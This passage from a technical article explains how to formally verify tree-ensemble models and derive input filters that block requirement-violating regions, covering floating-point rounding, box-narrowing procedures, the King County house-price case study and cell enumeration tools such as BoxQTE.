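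The ranges also apply only to the trained model they were computed for. If retraining moves the first tree's threshold from a = 8 to a = 8.2, the arm of the L extends beyond the first box, and the boxes miss the violating inputs in (8,8.2]×(6,8]. Even retraining on the same data may not reproduce the old model. According to XGBoost's documentation, results can differ slightly between runs because of multi-threading and the order in which the program adds floating-point numbers.

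Kumar therefore verifies the model again after each retraining. A filter also needs to be checked again, though this doesn't always take a full new search. One solver call can look for an input that lies outside all the old ranges and makes the new model violate the requirement. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the old filter still blocks every violating input, although it may now block more than necessary.

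### Exact arithmetic and rounding

An SMT solver calculates with exact numbers, but deployed models use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each addition. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits.

Rounding can move an input across the edge of a box. Suppose a system stores a = 8.0000001 as a 64-bit number and converts it to 32 bits for the model. The model then receives a = 8, and with b = 7 its output is 3. If the filter checks the original value against the box [2,8]×[2,8], it lets the input through because 8.0000001 is greater than 8. The filter should therefore apply the same rounding to each input before checking it.

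Rounding can also change the sum of the leaf values. Suppose that the second tree's value on (2, 6] is 0.99999994 instead of 1. In the cell (2,4]×(2,6], the exact output is 2.99999994, which meets the requirement y < 3. But 32-bit numbers just below 3 are about 0.0000002 apart, so the deployed model rounds the sum to 3 and breaks the requirement. The solver would still answer "unsatisfiable" for this cell, meaning that it found no violation. Checking counterexamples against the deployed model, as Kumar did, catches false alarms, but it can't catch a false "unsatisfiable", which comes with no input to test. The boxes contain every violating input only if the "unsatisfiable" answers are correct.

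The order of the additions matters too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Computed left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, or with the 1 added last, the result is 1.

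Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be correct for exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed model. Their proofs use plain sums, so they also apply to the final step of a tree ensemble. They hid a sum like this in a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested reliably detected this kind of manipulation.

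*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this matters for an honestly trained model, though again for neural networks. Murray examined a program that assumes exact arithmetic and certifies that no image within a given distance of a test image changes the network's answer. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the distances used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, found none.

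Murray then changed the digit network so that one layer added a huge constant and the next subtracted it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates at the normal distance were now false. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk for a model that its users trained themselves but a serious one for a model from an untrusted supplier. Tree ensembles are probably similar, since the rounding errors come from adding numbers of very different sizes.

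For tree ensembles, a safety margin solves most of the problem. Adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic changes the total by at most

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

whatever the order of the additions, as long as the total doesn't overflow. For a hundred leaf values whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is below 0.00006. If developers verify y < 2.9999 instead of y < 3, the ranges also contain every input that rounding pushes over the limit, at the cost of a few more needless blocks. Murray's own solution for neural networks is similar. It calculates a limit on the rounding error and demands that much extra margin before issuing a certificate.

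The verifier can also repeat the model's arithmetic. VoTE adds the leaf values as 32-bit numbers, the same way the training software does. For a random forest, it must also match the division, because summing the values and then dividing by the number of trees can round differently from dividing each value first. Szász and colleagues agree that a method that bounds the output can be reliable if it follows the deployed model's precision, rounding and order of additions. This requires a fixed order, which parallel hardware doesn't always provide.

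Verifying the deployed code itself would be the most direct solution, but general tools aren't ready for it, at least for neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

### Blocking violating inputs or admitting safe ones

A filter that works as a block-list lets no violating input through if it blocks an outer approximation of the violating set. The finished loop produces such an approximation for tree ensembles, and Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, compute one for neural networks by a different method. A filter can also work as an allow-list, which admits only an inner approximation of the safe set, the inputs in X that meet the safety requirement.

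An inner approximation of the violating set doesn't work as a block-list. Every input inside it is proven to violate the requirement, but a filter without leaks needs a proof that every input outside it satisfies the requirement. In the changed example, a filter that blocks only the column (2,4]×(2,8] leaks 14 of the 26 violating units. An inner approximation is still useful for diagnosing a failure or collecting examples for retraining.

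After a finished run, a block-list and an allow-list can describe the same filter, because everything in X outside the boxes is safe if the boxes contain the whole violating set. The two lists differ when the run is incomplete. If the search in the changed example stops after the first box, a block-list with that box lets through the 6 violating units beyond the gap. An allow-list would admit only the ranges that the verifier has already proved harmless, which are the four strips of 6 units each around the box and the 4 units recorded inside it. These make up 28 of the 74 harmless units in the domain, so the allow-list lets no violating inputs through but needlessly blocks 62% of the harmless units.

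Mistakes in the two lists also have different consequences. An allow-list that omits a range by accident stops too many inputs, and users are likely to complain, whereas the same mistake in a block-list lets violating inputs through, possibly without anyone noticing. For this reason, security engineers have long recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

A block-list also admits anything its designers didn't consider, such as a missing value or a = 12. Developers can fix this without a new search by having the filter admit an input only if every value is present and lies within X after rounding, and the input as a whole falls outside every range on the list.

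## Narrowing the boxes

In the worked example, the box [2,8]×[2,8] contains the whole violating set, but 16 of its 36 units of area are harmless. Sato and colleagues narrow a box by cutting it into pieces and discarding those that the verifier proves harmless. They choose where to cut using the no-violation ranges that the growth procedure recorded inside the box. The example has one such range, (4,5]×[2,6].

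### Cutting along a harmless strip

The division procedure works as follows:

1. Take the no-violation range that became final last. Sato and colleagues call it the outermost one, because the box grows away from the counterexample.
2. List its faces. With s variables there are 2s of them, a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Put them in some order.
3. Cut the whole box along the first face. The piece that contains the original counterexample becomes the core.
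4. Run the verifier on the piece cut off. Discard it if it contains no violating input, and otherwise add it to the list of violation ranges.
5. Cut the core along the next face in the same way, and continue until every face has had its turn.
6. If the core is still large and another no-violation range remains, repeat the procedure with that range. Otherwise, add the core to the list.

The core needs no check because it contains a known violation.

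In the example, the faces lie at a = 4, a = 5, b = 2 and b = 6. The face b = 2 runs along the edge of the box, so a cut there removes no area. Suppose the first cut is at b = 6. It separates the top of the box, [2,8]×(6,8], which contains violations and stays on the list. The next cut, at a = 5, takes (5,8]×[2,6] off the core. The verifier finds no violation there, so this piece, with an area of 12, is dropped. The cut at a = 4 then removes the no-violation range itself, which has an area of 4. This leaves the top piece, with an area of 12, and the core [2,4]×[2,6], with an area of 8. Apart from edges without area, these two boxes are exactly the violating set.

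The cut at a = 5 worked because inputs beyond the harmless strip were harmless too. Sato and colleagues expect this to happen often, because inputs beyond a strip resemble those in it and differ even more from the violating inputs near the counterexample. That is a reasonable guess, but a tree ensemble doesn't guarantee it. In the changed example with a second group of violations, the output is harmless for a between 8 and 9 and breaks the requirement again above 9. A wrong guess wastes a solver call and leaves some harmless inputs in the filter. It can't let a violating input past the filter, because the verifier checks every piece before the procedure discards it.

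The procedure needs a no-violation range to start, and coarse growth may not produce one. With r_a = 2, the example's box grows to [0,8]×[0,8] in a single pass. That pass records no harmless strip inside the box, so the procedure has nowhere to cut, and all 44 harmless units stay in the filter. Repeated halving with verification could still remove them, because it doesn't depend on recorded strips.

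### When to stop cutting

Sato and colleagues do not require a particular stopping rule, but they suggest the one they use, which is to continue only while the core's volume is at least r_b percent of the domain's. The box in the example takes up 36% of the domain, so with r_b = 10 the cutting begins. It leaves a core that takes up 8% of the domain, so the procedure would stop even if more no-violation ranges remained.

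The same r_b leaves wider boxes uncut when there are more inputs. With seven inputs, a box that spans half of every variable's range fills only 1/128, or 0.8%, of the domain's volume, so r_b = 10 leaves it uncut. A box that spans the same fraction of every range would have to span about 72% of each to reach 10%. Developers should therefore probably lower r_b as the number of inputs rises.

The rule applies only to the core. Sato and colleagues never cut the other pieces again, arguing that these can't contain another no-violation range because they lie outside the outermost one, but this isn't always true. Suppose one harmless strip, (4,5]×[2,6], stops the box [2,4]×[2,6] on the right, and another, [2,4]×(6,7], stops it above. The box then grows downwards and meets violations that let it expand to the right and then upwards. Both strips become final, the upper one last. Cutting along the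 upper strip's right face, a = 4, puts the whole right-hand strip into a piece that also contains violations, so that piece stays on the list intact. The filter is still safe, but it blocks more inputs than necessary.

### The order of the cuts

The result in the example depends on making the cut at b = 6 first. If the cut at a = 4 comes first, it separates off (4,8]×[2,8], which contains both the harmless notch and the violating arm of the L. Because of the arm, all 24 units stay on the list. Later cuts divide only the core, which by then contains only violating inputs, so they can't remove anything.

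Cutting first at a = 5 has a similar effect. The piece (5,8]×[2,8] contains part of the arm, so its 18 units stay. If the next cut is at b = 6, the cut at a = 4 can still discard the 4 units of the no-violation range, which reduces the total to 32.

| Order of the cuts | Share of all orders | Boxes | Total area | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 6 before a = 4 and a = 5 | 1/3 | 2 | 20 | 100% |
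| a = 5, then b = 6, then a = 4 | 1/6 | 3 | 32 | 62.5% |
| a = 5, then a = 4, then b = 6 | 1/6 | 4 | 36 | 56% |
| a = 4 before a = 5 and b = 6 | 1/3 | 3 | 36 | 56% |

Every order ends with the same core, since the counterexample always lies on the same side of a given face. The order affects only how the rest of the box is split. Half of the orders are worse than not cutting, because they replace one box with three or four that together block the same inputs. A program should keep the original box in that case.

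Four faces can be arranged in 24 orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. With s variables there are (2s)! orders, or about 87 billion for seven variables. Sato and colleagues see no way to tell in advance which order will work best, so they try r_c random ones (10 in their main experiment) and keep the result with the smallest total volume. Each order needs up to 2s solver calls, so ten orders with seven variables take at most 140 calls per no-violation range.

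Ten independent draws are plenty for the example. One third of the orders reach 20, so the chance that all ten draws miss them is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. That chance could be much higher with more variables. If only the orders that begin with one particular face out of 14 gave the best result, ten draws would miss them 48% of the time. Two runs on the same model can also produce different filters. Both would block every violating input, but one might block far more harmless inputs than the other.

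Choosing each cut for its immediate benefit seems better than choosing it at random. PRIM (Patient Rule Induction Method) does something like this in scenario discovery, the search for conditions under which a simulated system misbehaves. According to *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019), PRIM starts with a box around all the simulation runs and repeatedly cuts a small share of them off one side. Each time, it picks the cut that leaves the highest proportion of interesting runs, such as failures, in the box.

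In the worked example, PRIM's criterion would pick the wrong cut. It favours a = 4, which leaves a core that is 100% violating, compared with 78% for a = 5 and 33% for b = 6, but cutting at a = 4 can't reduce the area at all. A pure core suits PRIM because PRIM discards what it cuts off and can look for further boxes afterwards, whereas a leak-free filter has to keep every outer piece that contains a violation. Picking the cut that discards the most harmless area doesn't help either, because none of the possible first cuts discards any, and the benefit of b = 6 appears only at the second cut.

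The order of the cuts doesn't matter if every face cuts the whole box, including the pieces already separated from the core. The example then has six pieces. The verifier discards the two in the notch, which leaves 20 units in four boxes. Cutting this way never leaves a larger total than the best order, because any piece that an order discards is made up of smaller pieces that are all harmless. But two cuts per variable can produce 3ˢ pieces for s variables, or 2,187 for seven. Random orders take less computation in that case, while the full set of cuts seems better for two or three variables.

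### What makes a set of boxes usable

Sato and colleagues compare orders by volume, which is easy to calculate and needs no data about real inputs. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, similarly measure a model's fairness as the proportion of possible inputs for which changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, doesn't change the decision. They count only inputs on which the model is sufficiently confident. The weakness of such measures is that they give equal weight to every part of the domain, even parts where real inputs never occur.

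Sato and colleagues' house-price model, for example, has seven inputs. *Package 'KingCountyHouses'*, the documentation for a copy of the data, lists three of them as a house's living space, the living space above ground and the living space below ground. The first is the sum of the other two. One house has 2,170 square feet above ground and 400 below, for a total of 2,570. But the domain lets all three vary independently, so almost all of its volume consists of houses whose areas don't add up.

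A version with two inputs shows how this can lead to a worse choice of cuts. Let a be the total area of a house and b the area above ground, so no real house has b greater than a. Suppose the verifier has proved two parts of the box [2,8]×[2,8] harmless, and one order of cuts discards [2,5]×(5,8] while another discards (7,8]×[2,7]. The first order removes 9 units and the second only 5, so the volume criterion selects the first. But b is greater than a everywhere in [2,5]×(5,8], so the resulting filter blocks as many real houses as the uncut box did. The second order would have let some of them through.

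Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving the verifier the relation between the inputs as an extra condition, but they should do so only when narrowing. During growth, each strip beside a single point changes one input and holds the others fixed, so no point in the strip would satisfy the sum, and the box would never expand. During narrowing, the condition lets the procedure discard pieces cut off from the core if their only violations occur at impossible houses. The filter must then reject any input whose areas don't add up, since the proof no longer covers it.

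The share of real inputs that a filter blocks usually shows how much it restricts the model's use better than the share of volume does. The two can differ greatly, as in Kumar's earthquake model. The rule for sites far from an open edge applies only at distances above 2.5 km and with shaking below 0.35 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That region makes up about 2% of the domain's volume but contains only 4 of the 7,291 sites, or 0.05%. The rule can't be broken anywhere else, so a filter could block the whole region without growing or narrowing it. None of the four sites had lateral spreading, so a fallback that always answers "no spreading" would have been right each time, and narrowing the region would hardly be worth the solver calls.

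The two measures are closer for a weaker version of the rule, which applies only where the ground is also nearly flat, with a slope below 0.1%. Its region has 0.019% of the volume and contains one site, which is 0.014% of the data. Kumar's sites all come from one earthquake, though, and the mix of inputs could be different in the next earthquake.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023), which compares methods for drawing boxes around inputs with similar predictions, found a smaller difference of the same kind. Boxes built from a larger set of uniformly sampled points, instead of the training data, had slightly better average scores on new uniform samples but not on the training data. A method designed to produce boxes with small volume may likewise gain little on real inputs.

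Using real inputs to choose among the r_c orders would take little computation, because the verifier has already checked the pieces. The program only has to run the model on the recorded inputs, exclude those that break the requirement, and count how many of the rest each result would block. If results have equal counts, the program can use volume to choose between them.

The number of boxes also matters. One division with seven variables can produce up to 14 outer pieces and a core, and each further no-violation range can add another 14. A computer can quickly compare an input with thousands of boxes, but people can't review that many. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that highly fragmented regions are hard to interpret and impractical for planning a safe fallback. The same problem arises in scenario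 discovery. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a decision-tree method called CART often beats PRIM on coverage and purity, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis because CART frequently needs too many regions.

Readability also depends on how many inputs a box restricts. A limit at the edge of the domain can be left out, so "groundwater deeper than 5 metres" describes a box in four variables with a single condition. Engineers can judge whether such a condition makes sense and what the fallback should do there, which is much harder for a box with fourteen limits. Mitsubishi Electric (2025) describes a verification tool for tree ensembles that displays a pass/fail ratio and a map with stronger colours where errors are more frequent. This can help developers decide which failures to tackle first, but a filter still needs the exact limits.

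### Discarding only what is proved harmless

These criteria are for choosing between sets of boxes that all contain the whole violating set. A piece can be discarded only if the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", so a piece on which the solver runs out of time has to stay.

Random samples are not enough either. PRIM uses simulation runs to evaluate its cuts, which works for describing where most failures lie but can cut off failures in a narrow region. For example, a procedure that relied on Kumar's grid search would have discarded the thin band where the model breaks the distance rule.

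A piece is also worth keeping when no real input has ever fallen in it, because a lack of data is often why a model goes wrong. Kumar's model had only four training examples in the region of the distance rule, and it predicts spreading in part of that region although none of the four showed any. Keeping the piece does little harm while such inputs are rare, and the filter stops any that arrive.

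## The house-price case study

Sato and colleagues tested the whole method on a model that predicts house prices. It is an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 3, and its training data are house sales in King County in the United States. Kuruma and colleagues, who later used the same data and the same seven inputs, list the limits of each input:

- living space: 290 to 13,540 square feet
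- bedrooms: 0 to 33
- lot: 520 to 1,651,359 square feet
- condition: 1 to 5
- grade of construction and design: 1 to 13
- space above ground: 290 to 9,410 square feet
- basement: 0 to 4,820 square feet

Sato and colleagues used the solver Z3 on an ordinary desktop computer. They set the step r_a to 100 and the number of random cutting orders r_c to 10. They set r_b to 10, which means that a box with less than 10% of the domain's volume stays uncut. They checked three requirements.

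| Requirement | Result | Solver calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the living space is at least 7,000, the price is at least 500,000 | one box, cut into five | 822 | 1,064 s |
| 2. The price is above 50,000 | two boxes, not cut | 1,097 | 710 s |
| 3. The price is below 10,000,000 | proved | 1 | 1.5 s |

For the first two requirements, the solver accounted for more than 99% of the running time.

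### The box for requirement 1

The box for requirement 1 has a volume of 3.77 × 10²⁰. The limits above give the domain a volume of about 1.52 × 10²¹, so the box fills about a quarter of it. Cutting left five pieces that together hold 74% of the box's volume, or about 18% of the domain. Most of the discarded volume covers houses in condition 4 with at most 6,542 square feet above ground.

The 74% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because condition and grade take only whole values. The box runs from condition 1 to condition 4, a width of 3 that includes four possible values, so condition 4 makes up a third of the width but only a quarter of the values. Counting values instead of widths for these two inputs leaves about 79% of the box.

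The box starts at a living space of 6,977 square feet, although requirement 1 can't be broken below 7,000, because the box grows in steps of 133 square feet. That is a hundredth of the range of living space, 132.5, rounded up. When the lower side of the box was at 7,110, the next strip extended down to 6,977. The strip contained violating inputs between 7,000 and 7,110, so all of it was added to the box. The strip after that held only houses below 7,000 square feet, so growth stopped.

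Cutting didn't remove the extra 23 square feet because both pieces that include them also contain real violations. Developers can remove the extra area without the solver by adding the requirement's own condition, "living space at least 7,000", to the filter. This removes only about 0.15% of the remaining volume here, but it would remove more with a coarser step.

### The boxes for requirement 2

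The two boxes for requirement 2 fill about 0.01% and 0.12% of the domain, far below the 10% at which cutting begins. Sato and colleagues also tried r_b = 0.1, and cutting then reduced the volume to about 33%.

This result probably makes no difference to any real house, though it looks much better than the one for requirement 1. Only the second box is large enough to be cut at r_b = 0.1. It contains houses with 7,283 to 7,948 square feet of living space, at least 6,585 square feet above ground and a basement of at least 2,495. A real house's living space equals the sum of its above-ground and basement areas, which here is at least 9,080 square feet. No real house can therefore be in the box, so narrowing it lets no additional real house through.

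Sato and colleagues don't discuss this, and it doesn't show in their volume figures. The second box makes up 91% of the total volume for requirement 2.

### More trees, deeper trees and more inputs

To see how far the method scales, Sato and colleagues trained more models, changing one setting at a time, and stopped any run that reached 24 hours. The table shows some of the running times for different numbers of trees, all with a maximum depth of 3.

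| Trees | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Requirement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 min | 12 min | 1.5 s |
| 150 | 1.6 h | 3.6 h | 2.2 s |
| 180 | 6.4 h | 23.5 h | 58 s |
| 200 | 7.0 h | over 24 h | 11 min |
| 250 | 15.2 h | over 24 h | 1.9 h |
| 320 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 20 h |

The slowdown comes from both slower solver calls and more of them. For requirement 1, the number of calls stayed between about 600 and 830, while the average time per call rose from 1.3 seconds at 100 trees to 69 seconds at 250. For requirement 2, the number of calls mattered more at first. It rose from 1,097 at 100 trees to 10,147 at 130, although the average call became faster. A faster solver would help with both requirements, but only requirement 2 needs a growth procedure that makes fewer solver calls.

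Requirement 3 is a useful comparison because it holds, so the method needs only one call and never grows a box. That call still took 20 hours with 320 trees and didn't finish with 330. At 330 trees, the proof alone takes more than a day, however the method grows boxes.

Depth has a stronger effect. For requirement 1 with 100 trees, the running time was 9 seconds at depth 2, 18 minutes at depth 3 and 4.7 hours at depth 4. At depth 5, Sato and colleagues let the run continue past the limit, and it finished after about 70 hours. They attribute the effect of depth to the length of the formula, which roughly doubles with each level, but that can't fully explain the increase. From depth 4 to depth 5, the average call time only doubled, from 23 to 46 seconds, while the total time grew about fifteenfold. The number of calls must therefore have risen from 738 to roughly 5,500.

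The number of inputs has a weaker and less regular effect. Sato and colleagues varied it from 2 to 18, and every run finished within 24 hours. For requirement 1, the run with 13 inputs took 9.5 hours, but the run with 14 took only 7.5 minutes.

With 15 inputs, each of the three requirements took one solver call. A run that finds a counterexample needs many more calls to grow a box, so a single call means the solver proved the requirement. The model with 15 inputs therefore met all three requirements, whereas the models with 14 and 16 inputs broke the first two. Changing the inputs and retraining can apparently remove a violation altogether, but a developer couldn't have predicted from these results that 15 inputs would work. Sato and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the 15-input model.

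They conclude that the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5. These limits seem too generous when combined. The runs with many trees all had depth 3, and the runs with deeper trees all had 100 trees. Requirement 2 already took 15 hours with 100 trees of depth 4, so 200 trees of that depth would very likely exceed the time limit.

### Trading precision for time

When the run for requirement 2 timed out at 190 trees, Sato and colleagues tried coarser settings (r_a = 20, r_b = 30 and r_c = 5), which made the steps about five times as wide for inputs with large ranges. The runs with 190 to 220 trees then finished in 11 to 19 hours, but the run with 230 trees still did not finish.

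The reduction in time came with a larger blocked region. At 130 trees, the time fell from 3,258 to 1,992 seconds, but the total volume of the boxes more than tripled, from 7.34 × 10¹⁹ to 2.37 × 10²⁰. The next table gives the volumes as shares of the domain. These totals count any overlap between boxes more than once.

| Trees | Time, fine settings | Time, coarse settings | Volume, fine | Volume, coarse |
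|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 710 s | 477 s | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| 130 | 3,258 s | 1,992 s | 4.8% | 16% |
| 160 | 37,227 s | 15,290 s | 21% | 26% |
| 170 | 53,507 s | 21,507 s | 16% | 52% |
| 190 | over 24 h | 42,611 s | none | 53% |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in calls. At 130 trees, the coarse settings cut the number of calls from 10,147 to 750, but the average call took eight times as long, probably because a wider strip includes more cells for the solver to rule out. Sato and colleagues changed all three parameters at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

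The extra volume from the coarse settings is also hard to predict. They produced about a quarter more volume at 160 trees and more than three times the volume at 170. In the worst of these cases, the filter would cover about half the domain to enforce a rule as modest as "the price is above 50,000".

Even with the fine settings, the blocked share rose from 0.14% at 100 trees to 21% at 160. Either the larger models broke the requirement on far more inputs, or the boxes fitted the violating sets less well. The box volumes alone don't show which, because they also include harmless inputs.

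### Missing measurements

Sato and colleagues didn't measure purity, the fraction of a box's inputs that violate the requirement. The 74% for requirement 1 only compares the boxes after cutting with the box before cutting. Without purity, we can't tell whether the remaining pieces consist almost entirely of violating inputs or almost entirely of harmless ones.

A program could easily have estimated the purity without a solver by drawing random points inside the boxes, running the model on each and counting the violations. Ten thousand points would usually give the purity to within about one percentage point. Each piece contains at least one violating input, so a result near zero would mean that violations fill only a small part of the boxes and that more cutting might be worthwhile.

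Sato and colleagues also don't report how many of the recorded houses their filters would block, though this would only require checking each house against the five or two boxes. They argue about how the mesh and hypercube strategies compare with boxes, but they didn't run either strategy. The cutting orders are random, and the paper gives only one result per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

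Sato and colleagues evaluated their method on only one dataset and list tests on others as future work. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, they describe the same case study and again name the number and depth of the trees as the factors that decide whether the method is applicable. The main visible changes are in wording, such as "attribute value" for an input and "prediction value" for an output. Matsunaga and Yoshimura later tested their own method of enumerating and summarising violations on four datasets, and report faster verification and better regions than existing methods. Their results are broader evidence that such regions can be computed, but they come from a different algorithm.

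### Reducing the model before verification

To address the long solving times, Kuruma and colleagues simplify the model before passing it to the solver. Their house-price model also has 100 trees, with a total of 779 leaves and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of paths. They simplify it in two ways.

The first is to delete every path that no input in the checked region can follow, which loses no precision. For example, if a requirement concerns only houses with at least 7,000 square feet of living space, no such house can follow a path that starts with "living space below 5,000".

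The second is to replace a tree that has little influence on the output with a range. If the largest and smallest leaf values of a tree differ by no more than a chosen threshold, the formula leaves out the tree's paths and only requires its value to lie between those two values. In the worked example, each tree's values differ by at most 2. Replacing the second tree leaves 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2, so the reduced formula allows an output of 3 wherever the first tree gives at least 1. This region is the whole band (2,8]×[0,10], which has an area of 60, while the violating set has an area of 20. The solver could now return a = 3, b = 1, where the real output is 2.

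Such a false counterexample is easy to detect by running the original model on it. A proof that the reduced model has no violation also holds for the original, because the range includes every value the tree can produce.

Kuruma and colleagues tested this on three requirements. Their earlier tool took 2,296 seconds to prove that the price stays below 10 million. With a threshold of 150,000 dollars, the reduction replaced 40 of the 100 trees, and the proof took 101 seconds, which is about 23 times faster. At 160,000 dollars, it replaced one more tree, and the solver returned a false counterexample. A slightly higher threshold can therefore make the proof fail, so finding a useful one takes some trial and error. The reduction itself takes a fraction of a second, so a failed attempt takes little time when the false counterexample appears quickly, as it did here after 2.2 seconds.

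The gain was smaller for a requirement that luxury houses, those with a living space of at least 7,000 and a grade of at least 12, have a price of at least 500,000. The earlier tool proved it in 38 seconds. Deleting 278 irrelevant paths out of 779 saved less than 2 seconds, while replacing 16 trees reduced the time to 13 seconds.

The model broke the remaining requirement, a price of at least 100,000 dollars, and the solver found a counterexample in about half a second with or without reduction. The counterexample is another impossible house, with 11,105 square feet of living space but only 5,460 square feet above and below ground combined. The model predicted a price of −223,680 dollars for it.

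These times also show that similar models can take very different amounts of time to analyze. In the 2019 study, proving that the price stays below 10 million took 1.5 seconds for a model with the same inputs and number of trees as the 2022 model. The earlier tool took about 1,500 times as long for the 2022 model, despite running on a newer processor. The limit of about 200 trees is therefore only a rough guide, even for models trained on the same data.

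Kuruma and colleagues verify requirements but don't extract ranges, though both reductions could make boxes grow faster. Deleting paths seems particularly suitable because each strip is narrow in one variable, so many paths can't apply to it. Replacing trees is riskier for precision because a false counterexample can add a harmless strip to the box unless the program rechecks the strip with the full model.

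## Exact violating regions in tree ensembles

A tree ensemble gives the same output everywhere in a cell. If a requirement concerns only the output, one counterexample therefore shows that every input in its cell violates it. A filter can block exactly the violating cells, without blocking any input that meets the requirement. The main obstacle is that an ensemble can have a huge number of cells.

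### Cells as filter conditions

Sato and colleagues describe this alternative but decide against it. Running the model on a counterexample shows which leaf the counterexample reaches in each tree. The tests on the way to those leaves form its path condition, and the inputs that satisfy this condition make up its cell. For the counterexample (3, 5), the first tree's path requires 2 < a ≤ 4 and the second tree's requires 2 < b ≤ 6. The cell is (2,4]×(2,6], and the model outputs 3 everywhere in it.

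If the requirement also depends on the input, only part of a cell may break it. Sato and colleagues substitute the cell's known output into the negated requirement, which leaves a condition on the input alone. Suppose the house-price model outputs 499,999 in some cell. That is below the minimum of 500,000 in requirement 1 of the case study, so a house in this cell breaks the requirement exactly when its living space is at least 7,000 square feet. The filter stores that condition together with the path condition.

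Sato and colleagues' outer loop can collect all such regions if it stores the counterexample's cell each time instead of growing a box. In the worked example, the loop finds three of the 16 cells:

- (2,4]×(2,6], with an area of 8
- (2,4]×(6,8], with an area of 4
- (4,8]×(6,8], with an area of 8

A fourth call proved there were no others. Growing a single box around the same violations took 36 calls, and that box also contained 16 units of harmless inputs.

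Two boxes can merge into one if they touch in one variable and have the same limits in all the others. The first two cells merge into the column (2,4]×(2,8], and the third cell remains as a second box. A filter with these two boxes has full coverage and full purity.

### How many cells there are

Sato and colleagues reject this approach because an ensemble of 100 trees with two paths each has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of paths. Many violating cells may differ in only a few trees, and the verifier would return them one at a time.

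However, most of these combinations are empty if the model has few inputs. A hundred two-path trees contain only 100 thresholds. With seven input variables, they create the most cells when spread evenly, with 14 on each of five variables and 15 on each of the other two. That gives 15⁵ × 16², or about 194 million cells. All 2¹⁰⁰ combinations can occur only if each of the 100 trees tests a different variable.

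The objection is still partly right. If all 194 million cells violated the requirement, listing them at one solver call per second would take about six years, and deeper trees have more thresholds and usually many more cells. But the number of calls the loop makes depends on the number of violating cells, which can be small even in a large model. As Kumar points out, each solver query covers all cells at once, so the harmless ones don't need separate calls.

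Some tools avoid the empty combinations from the start. Devos and colleagues prove that their search tool, Veritas, can reach every non-empty combination and never completes an empty one. The first version of VoTE, from *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, also follows only non-empty combinations. When a cell breaks the requirement, VoTE returns the whole cell with its output and stops. If it continued, it would list all the violating cells, as a filter needs, but only for models small enough to enumerate.

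*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* describes an extended version of VoTE that computes output bounds. These bounds can also show that every input in a region violates the requirement. On the column (2,4]×(2,8], for example, the first tree's value is 2 and the second tree's is at least 1, so the output is at least 3 throughout. A program could therefore add the column to the filter without checking its two cells separately.

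Another option is to compute the whole ensemble's output once and store it compactly. Naik and colleagues tested this with an algebraic decision diagram, a graph in which identical parts of the calculation appear only once. This method was faster than general counting tools on small ensembles but scaled poorly to larger ones. They also suggest that the total number of tests in the trees is a better measure of size than the number and depth of the trees.

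### Pairs of cells in BoxQTE

Zhao and colleagues enumerate cells for requirements that compare two inputs, which a filter cannot check from one output. Their tool, BoxQTE, handles robustness and fairness. They call a model robust if changing the variables, each within a set tolerance, never changes the predicted class. For fairness, the second input must also differ from the first in a sensitive attribute, by any amount. As in their fairness measure, they consider only inputs that the model classifies with enough confidence.

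Whether an input violates such a requirement depends on its own cell and on the cells within reach. Suppose the worked example raises an alarm when y ≥ 3, and a change of up to 0.5 in each input must not switch the alarm on or off. The notch of the L, (4,8]×(2,6], raises no alarm, but some of its inputs lie close to cells that do:

- From (4,4.5]×(2,6], a small decrease in a leads into the cell (2,4]×(2,6]. This strip has an area of 2.
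- From (4,8]×(5.5,6], a small increase in b leads into the cell (4,8]×(6,8]. This strip also has an area of 2.

The strips overlap in a corner of area 0.25, so 3.75 of the notch's 16 units of area violate the requirement. BoxQTE obtains each strip by widening the second cell by the tolerance on every side and intersecting the result with the first cell.

To find the pairs, BoxQTE gives the solver a formula with two copies of the model and extra variables that record which leaf each input reaches. Each solution identifies two cells with different predictions. BoxQTE calculates the violating region for that pair, excludes the pair and searches for the next. Once a cell has no more pairs, the union of its regions is exactly the part of the cell that violates the requirement. Cells are independent, so BoxQTE can process them in parallel.

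Many pairs are redundant. In the example, the notch also lies within reach of the cell (2,4]×(6,8], but only from the corner where the two strips overlap. BoxQTE avoids such pairs by box blocking. After it processes a partner cell, it excludes all inputs within reach of that cell from the rest of the search.

### Bounds before the run is complete

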